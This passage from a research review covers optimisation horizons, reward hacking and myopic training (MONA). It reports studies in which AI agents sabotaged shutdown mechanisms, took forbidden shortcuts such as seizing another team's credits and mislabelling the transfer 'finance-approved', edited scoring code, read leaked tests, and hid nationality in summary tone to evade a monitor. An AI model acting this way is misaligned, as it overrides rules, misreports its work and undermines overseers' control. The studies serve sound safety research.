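The first step, which assumes that the agent will try to obtain reward, is the most doubtful. In reinforcement learning, the reward adjusts the agent's network during training, but the trained agent need not represent the reward or seek it. A robot might just learn to deliver coffee. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that explicitly learns to predict reward and searches for plans that maximise it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and their drawbacks, including myopia, which makes γᵈ too small for the detour to be worthwhile. Cohen later joined other researchers in proposing a ban on some advanced long-term planners.

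### Tools in a game of hide-and-seek

Trained agents do learn detours. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned points while they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned points when they could see a hider. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned points.

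The hiders learned to use this time to block doorways with boxes and lock the boxes in place. The seekers learned to fetch ramps and climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Training can credit a box move made 50 steps before the first point only if the optimisation horizon is long enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that point would have 0.5 percent of its full weight, and with γ = 0.99 it would have 61 percent.

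Putting the ramps away also deprived the seekers of something they needed. That was part of the game, but the training method does not distinguish an opponent in a game from a supervisor.

### Do language models take forbidden shortcuts?

Early tests on language models produced results that were hard to interpret. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then showed that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour, because telling a model both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may leave it unclear which instruction takes priority. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid this ambiguity by checking a model's decisions for logical inconsistencies.

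*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) introduced a more realistic test. It gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving a training run before a scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or disabling the shutdown controls. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, and the models had to find the rules in the files provided. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

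The researchers ran each task in eight versions, three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The model is being watched | 6 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| The task is critical | 4 |
| The task is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
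| The shortcut is allowed | 17 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | 1 |
| The official route is blocked | 37 |

This pattern fits the detour inequality. Blocking the official route cuts r to almost nothing, so a shortcut is worth taking at any γ above 0. Making the task more important multiplies r and R by the same factor, so the comparison doesn't change. If the shortcut is useless, R is no greater than r and the detour can't be worth taking. But any system that keeps trying to finish its task would behave the same way, so the pattern doesn't show that the models weighed future rewards.

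The run records suggest that the models were persisting with their tasks more than scheming. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 83 of the 86 cases, the model took the shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before breaking or bypassing them. When the official route left a cloud budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models misdescribed what they had done, and one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers found no evidence of coherent long-term planning against the user.

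Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 runs, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

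Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 runs, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

The results support a narrower claim than Bostrom's. Each model sometimes broke a rule to achieve its assigned goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals seek the same things. Testing this would require varying the goals while keeping the opportunities fixed.

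None of these language-model tests varied the horizon. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short, and the shortcut usually solved the problem immediately, so the delay d was close to zero. Researchers could lengthen the delay between the shortcut and its benefit, or vary how much work remains afterwards. If the inequality describes these models, they should take the shortcut less often as the delay grows and more often when more work remains. Testing the optimisation horizon would be harder because it would require training models that differ only in γ.

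## Reward hacking over many steps, 2016–2026

Some detours let a system exploit a fault in its scoring. Suppose a sensor on each desk gives the coffee robot a point whenever a cup is placed on the sensor. The robot can earn another point within seconds by lifting a cup and putting it back down. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward while defeating its purpose. The robot could also unplug the sensor, carry it to the kitchen and put cups on it there all day. That is a *multi-step reward hack*, because the early steps earn nothing and only set up a later gain.

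A longer optimisation horizon can create the sensor-moving hack, but the cup-lifting hack doesn't need one. Lifting the cup earns reward almost at once, so training can reinforce it even at a low γ. If moving the sensor takes 100 steps and then lets the robot score ten times as fast as it could by making deliveries, the hack yields more discounted reward than deliveries only when γ exceeds 0.977. The same threshold applies to any other detour of that length and reward. Training methods that make agents short-sighted, such as MONA, aim to rule out hacks that take many steps to set up.

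Many reward hacks are shortcuts that reach the same reward sooner than honest work. Suppose a job earns one point on completion, and an agent can do it honestly in eight steps or fake it in two. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, faking it is worth 0.81 points and honest work 0.43. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.98 and 0.92. The shortcut is worth more at every γ between 0 and 1, but its advantage shrinks as γ approaches 1 and the horizon lengthens.

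### The boat that went in circles

The best-known reward hack needed little foresight. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

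In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent can learn to circle through the same targets by counting rewards only as far ahead as the next few. A longer horizon wouldn't have discouraged this, because circling scored more points than finishing the course normally could. Google DeepMind (2020) blames the intermediate points, which designers often add to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such points are safe if the agent gains them for progress and loses them when it falls back, since a full circle then adds nothing to its score. In CoastRunners, the agent gained points from the targets again on every lap.

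If the game had also rewarded finishing, the planning horizon would have mattered. Suppose circling earns 1 point per second forever, while finishing takes 100 seconds and earns a single 500-point bonus.

| γ (per second) | Value of circling | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 100 | 183 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 452 | Circle |

As the planning horizon gets longer, this hack disappears and then returns, because a very far-sighted agent counts all the laps it could make after the race would have ended.

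### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments, then scored the agents on the true reward that each proxy stood in for.

| Environment | True reward | One of the proxies | What larger networks did |
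|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Short commutes and gentle acceleration | Average speed in place of commute time | Stopped a car from merging |
| Covid-19 policy | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Left out political cost | Imposed restrictions before infections were visible |
| Blood glucose control | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, which cost more overall |
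| The Atari game Riverraid | Game score | Surviving while shooting as little as possible | Flew better and scored more |

The traffic hack works because one stopped car lowers the average speed only slightly. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If it never merges, its passenger doesn't arrive, but the other cars can drive at 100 km/h and the average is 95 km/h.

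The researchers mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward still tended to rise and fall together, so a strong correlation between them doesn't rule out hacking.

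They also varied three other capabilities, each in one environment. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true reward, and more Covid-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered it slightly.

Pan and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so their evidence about it is indirect. They took most of their training settings from existing code, and the discount factor apparently stayed the same as the networks grew. Stopping the merging car earns reward within moments, much like the boat's circles. Early Covid-19 restrictions are closer to a multi-step plan, since they impose a burden now and reduce infections later. The larger network found that plan and the smaller one didn't, which suggests that a long enough horizon permits such a plan but doesn't ensure that an agent will find it.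 It is debatable whether this case is a hack, because the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low and did badly only if one counts the political harm of acting early.

### A longer horizon that improved play

OpenAI varied the horizon directly in OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2 at a level above professional players. A game can last tens of thousands of steps of 0.133 seconds each. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and resumed its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons raised the agent's win rate against its earlier self, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. The researchers used a skilled agent because they didn't expect unskilled agents to plan that far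 ahead.

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor of about 0.999841, which corresponds to a horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes. A reward five minutes away keeps 70 percent of its weight at that factor, compared with 21 percent at a factor of 0.9993. The higher factor gave destroying towers and winning the game more weight relative to quick gains, such as killing an opponent. Those later rewards were close to what the designers wanted, so giving them more weight made the agents play better. If the later rewards had been faulty, the same change would have strengthened the agents' incentive to exploit the fault.

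### Coding agents that cheat

The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, so it couldn't identify its behavior as cheating, but language models often can. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that agents changed the code that scored them, copied stored answers or interfered with timing. After one such hack, the evaluators asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on that task. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts.

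o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. METR suggests three possible reasons: o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks were harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. The search for hacks may be a fourth. Evaluators read every run in the three RE-Bench task families where they had found high-scoring hacks, and this turned up many failed attempts. On HCAST they reviewed only the runs that another model had flagged.

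In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 computing tasks and left a folder with the solution and the tests where the agent could find it. Software recorded whenever the agent opened those files, so the researchers did not have to rely on a reviewer's judgement. They then varied the warning in the prompt.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
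|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, since developers rarely know in advance which hack an agent will find. It roughly halved the rate for four models but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The software detected only the planted hacks, so the rates leave out any others. But the first column probably includes some innocent exploration, because the note in the folder described the files without forbidding anyone to open them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

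Prompts also had a mixed effect on cheating in hacking challenges, in which models search for a hidden string of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the strictest of three prompts reduced cheating across 22 models from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but increased it for four of them.

### Whether longer tasks bring more hacking

Benchmarks tend to show more reward hacking on longer tasks, but those tasks also differ in other ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown by length. It joins office-style computing tasks into chains in which each step needs the results of the one before. Hacking was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and levelled off at six and seven.

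If longer chains only gave agents more opportunities to hack, the hacking rate would rise steadily instead of jumping and then leveling off. For example, a 1 percent chance of hacking at each step would lead to hacking in 2 percent of two-step chains and 7 percent of seven-step ones. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or measurements. The jump may therefore come from the type of step rather than the number of steps. The evidence for the jump is also limited. Each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five corresponds to about 5 chains out of 65.

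The timing of hacks is also evidence against a constant risk per step. Roth and colleagues found that half of the first hacks in their tests came in the first quarter of a run. Agents often look through the available files early, so a longer run may add little risk if the tempting file was there from the start.

Difficulty is a better-supported explanation. Thaman made harder versions of each task without changing the available hacks. A typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the hacking rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. This is as expected if most hacks are shortcuts, since only the honest route got longer. In one run, o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grader in two tool calls, when honest work takes about eight. But the harder versions also had tighter time and memory limits,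 so they don't isolate the effect of length. Roth and colleagues also saw more hacking on harder tasks, but they measured difficulty by how long models took, so their results can't separate difficulty from length.

Checking may also be weaker on long tasks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three models to look for ways to pass 1,860 computing tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, without shortening the tasks, hacking fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs and the success rate barely changed.

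Large programs are especially hard to check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming jobs, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. The study measured hacking as the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

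Much of that gap came from features that worked alone but failed together, which is closer to unfinished engineering than to cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare, but one agent wrote a "compiler" that merely stored the right outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program guiding the agent had already produced a real compiler but discarded it because it passed only 53 percent of the visible tests. Showing the agents more of the combined tests reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

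Some hacks on the longest tasks take many steps to set up. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers software jobs lasting several hours and found that some attempted exploits took more than 30 or 40 steps. On 15 of the 20 audited tasks, at least one agent attempted a hack, but no hack earned a reward. The attempts used between 5 and 45 percent as much text as honest runs on the same task, so even these long hacks were shortcuts. None of these benchmarks varied the optimisation horizon, and these results give no reason to think that a long horizon caused the hacking.

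A long job can also raise the risk of reward hacking by leaving a record of earlier hacks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of agents that shared their work. When told that passing the visible tests was enough, a third of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent among those that had not. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that honest mistakes became more likely when a model's history already contained some.

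### Cheating rates in late 2026

By late 2026, the strongest models were among those that cheated least, which is evidence that neither longer tasks nor greater ability makes reward hacking inevitable. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

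Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent freeing up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. Gray Swan's rates therefore aren't comparable with those from Terminal Bench. An average over all 25 scenarios also can't show whether cheating rises with task length.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested leading AI models for cheating by running each one 475 times on cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some models attacked systems outside the test, and in July 2026 agents in another evaluation hacked into a real company. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models, "and not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by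 Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The tests differ too much to show how far cheating fell between the summer and December. Low rates are also harder to interpret if developers have trained their models against the hacks they can detect. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then fixing them.

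## Training agents to be short-sighted, 2014–2026

Penalising a reward hack works only if a person or a monitoring program notices it, whereas short-sighted, or *myopic*, training doesn't require detection. If later rewards never reinforce an action, training gives an agent no incentive to take the early steps of a multi-step reward hack. Jiang and colleagues recommended shorter horizons because world models are inaccurate. Supporters of myopic training distrust the reward instead, so they may want a short horizon even with a perfect world model.

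### Judging actions instead of outcomes

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks whichever action its operator would rate best on reflection. Christiano offered it as an alternative to agents that pursue an objective in the world. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which reproduces his proposal, starts from the worry that machines as clever as people, pursuing their own objectives, might shape the future as much as people do.

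If the coffee robot worked this way, it would fetch the trolley because its operator knows that trolleys are useful, even though the robot never works out how many cups it could deliver with one. It wouldn't unplug a desk sensor, because the operator would see no point in that. The operator supplies the foresight, so a person can understand the robot's long-term plans.

### How γ = 0 can fail

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor γ to 0, the obvious way to make training myopic, can fail. They tested this with a game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward also depends on its previous move.

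| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only when γ is above 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. With a standard learning method, the agents almost always defected.

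The researchers then added an outer training loop, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. The loop trained several agents side by side and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 points per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the loop tended to keep cooperators, although each agent's own training still favoured defecting. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the loop replaced agents frequently.

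Agents cooperated even when the loop compared them on a single step's reward. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so its latest reward tends to be higher.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action brings, failed without any outer loop. With γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous move, so its estimate for cooperating came mainly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting came mainly from steps that followed defection. The two estimates ended up nearly equal.

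Krueger and colleagues found that repeatedly moving the agents between copies of the game was a partial remedy, because a different agent then collected the benefit of each cooperative move. Cooperation fell close to its level without an outer loop, though it still reached 20 percent in one setting. The remedy didn't work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made a recommendation program more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

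A company could create an outer loop by accident. If it trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the best results after a month, it is selecting for behavior that works well over a month.

### MONA's objective

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind combined myopic training with a form of Christiano's approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, named the method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action at step 1, the two training methods try to make these quantities large:

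Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both count the immediate reward, r₁, when training the first action. MONA adds the overseer's approval, A₁, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model. At step 2, MONA trains the second action on r₂ + A₂, and neither number affects how it trains the first.

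The approval replaces all the later rewards. In the earlier trolley example, an overseer could award 3.7 points, the trip's value at γ = 0.99, for setting off towards the trolley. The robot would then learn to fetch it, even though it is trained to look only one step ahead. Unplugging a desk sensor also earns no reward at first. The robot gets little approval for doing so, because an overseer who doesn't foresee the trick sees only wasted time, and one who does foresee it objects.

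Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval correctly forecasts how much reward that policy would collect after each action. If the approval instead correctly forecasts how much reward an expert would collect, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because at each step it takes the action with the highest forecast rather than copying the expert.

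They also compared the agents' incentives. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

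### Code, loans and a camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings built so that a multi-step hack would be rewarded. Within each setting, both methods used the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards reinforced earlier actions. The percentages for the third setting come from data the researchers released, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

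| Setting | Multi-step hack | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Write trivial tests that any code can pass | Learned the hack and did badly on hidden tests | Lower score on its own tests, better on hidden ones |
| Summarising loan applications, then deciding | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Learned the hack and scored more than is possible without using nationality | Roughly the best score possible without using nationality |
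| Pushing a box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in a second box | 91.5% hacked, 7.7% behaved as intended | 0.0% hacked, 99.9% behaved as intended |

In the coding task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not instructed to rate how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on how many of the ten tests it passed.

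After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was hacking consistently. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a "bad programmer", because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to show an improvement. The experiment therefore shows that the hack can arise, but not how often it would in normal training.

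It is less clear why MONA avoided the trivial tests. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan pointed out that ten trivial tests can be just as correct as ten thorough ones, so if only correctness counted, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer the thorough ones. Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, replied that the model had little initial tendency to write trivial tests, and that the rating model probably favoured thorough ones anyway, as a person would. The researchers didn't try rewarding correctness alone. MONA stops later rewards from reinforcing the first step of a hack, but something else has to make that step less attractive than honest work.

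In the loan task, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. In these invented applications, the "right" decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and their cash flow 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

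With ordinary training, the agent scored well above that limit, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, who was marked for acceptance in the data, and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

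About three months after publication, Farquhar and colleagues added several checks and findings to the paper. They had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty in one loan experiment, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, a model can learn to conceal its reasoning even when nobody penalises it for being open.

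They also checked whether the loan hack took two steps. They had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy picked up the tone almost as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between steps. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had adapted to each other.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

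### A longer horizon in the camera world

The researchers varied the optimisation horizon only in the third setting. There, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, which should limit the agent to one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect points for both boxes.

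With a perfect overseer, an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With random errors in the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the errors were large, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very unreliable approval.

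The researchers then changed the setup so that the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared, as the detour inequality predicts. Developers rarely know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they usually can't tell which horizon is safe.

MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in a single box instead. The method therefore changes what training reinforces, in addition to keeping agents from discovering the hack.

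The nearly perfect result depends on having an almost perfect overseer. The researchers computed the best way to push in exactly one box, then based the overseer's approval of each action on how well it fitted that solution. If people already had the solution to a real task, they would have less need to train an agent.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Suppose the coffee robot's overseer rates the morning's actions in the evening, based on the day's points. Unplugging the sensor gets a high rating because it led to a very high score. The rating thus carries the later reward back to the first step of the hack, which is what setting γ to 0 was meant to prevent.

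Farquhar and colleagues showed a version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, then rated the summary by whether that decision earned a point. The agent still had a one-step horizon, but it again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone.

The paper ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

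1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result sets the approval.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
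6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third is riskier than it sounds. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper. But the researchers warn in the paper that traders who noticed the hidden nationality signal would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

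A person can make the same mistake. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo argued that an imagined outcome can fool an overseer much as a real one can. In the AXRP interview, Filan said the danger arises when the overseer foresees the good result but not how the agent will get it. For example, if an agent sets up a company to meet a profit target, the overseer might see that the company will probably succeed, but not that it will do so by breaking the law. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't approve the hack, and one who foresees both the score and the dishonest means will reject it.

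Lindner accepted that this would defeat MONA and said the researchers had no general way to design approval that avoids it. He thinks such cases are uncommon, because someone who can predict a result usually has some idea of how it will happen. That seems reasonable for clicks on a web page but less so when an agent hands work to other agents or companies.

### What MONA doesn't prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and printed the stored answer. A penalty for long programs, separate from MONA, reduced the reward for doing this. Telling users what they want to hear is also a single-step hack, because it can earn a high rating immediately.

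MONA's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on step size. In one of Thaman's tests, o3 copied answers from a grading file in two tool calls. If developers count each call as a step, the agent gets no reward for opening the file unless the overseer approves. If they count the whole job as one step, MONA doesn't help, because the entire hack happens within that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one and that no single step can do unacceptable harm.

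MONA also does not guarantee that an agent won't plan ahead. Its training gives no incentive for a multi-step hack, but an agent may have acquired goals in some other way and pursue them across steps. Or each step toward a serious hack might happen to look best to the overseer.

The method's main drawback is that agents miss good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought the same would have trained the program not to play it.

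Filan doubts that the example is so clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often judge ideas they couldn't have come up with. Lindner made the same point about research proposals and expects that MONA agents could become much better at research than their overseers. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. This would help measure how much performance is lost, which the three MONA experiments couldn't do because their rewards were deliberately faulty.

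Readers of the blog post also asked whether the method would work for an agent that uses a computer, and why companies hadn't adopted it. One of the authors replied that an overseer would sometimes approve a click on the wrong link but would then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient rather than useless. The author also recommended showing the overseer the screen immediately after each click. This gives the overseer a little information about outcomes, but the agent makes fewer basic errors.

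The reply about adoption was that MONA usually lowers the measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. The paper likewise advises developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA. That advice dates from early 2025, before METR reported o3's hacks on research tasks.

### When a longer horizon adds no capability

MONA can also use a horizon longer than one step but shorter than the whole task. Training then counts the rewards for the next few steps and adds the overseer's approval of where the agent ends up. Unlike a discount factor, this gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cut-off, though they can still have an indirect effect. With a two-step horizon, for example, an action gets credit for the next reward, but the next action has itself been trained partly on the reward after that.

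Farquhar and colleagues treat a longer horizon as generally producing a more capable agent with more scope for hacking, but they give a counterexample. In a three-step task, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 points and an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. Rewards like these produce those totals:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
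| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower one. A three-step agent, whose horizon covers the whole task, takes the upper path again. Extending the horizon only part of the way can therefore reduce total reward, although optimising over the whole task never does.

The one-step agent did well here only by luck, and it could also reach a hack by luck. If the first step of a long hack happens to earn a high reward on its own, an agent may take it and then find the rest within its short horizon. The researchers therefore couldn't prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks above a certain length. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for long hacks.

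### Approval learned from data

Heath's 2026 study replaced the camera world's perfect overseer with one learned from data. One simple program estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the difference served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

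That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once. An agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to hack, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or started hacking.

The design also gives up part of MONA's appeal. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise, but to train the second program, someone has to identify which past runs were hacks.

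### Agents that don't mind how long they run

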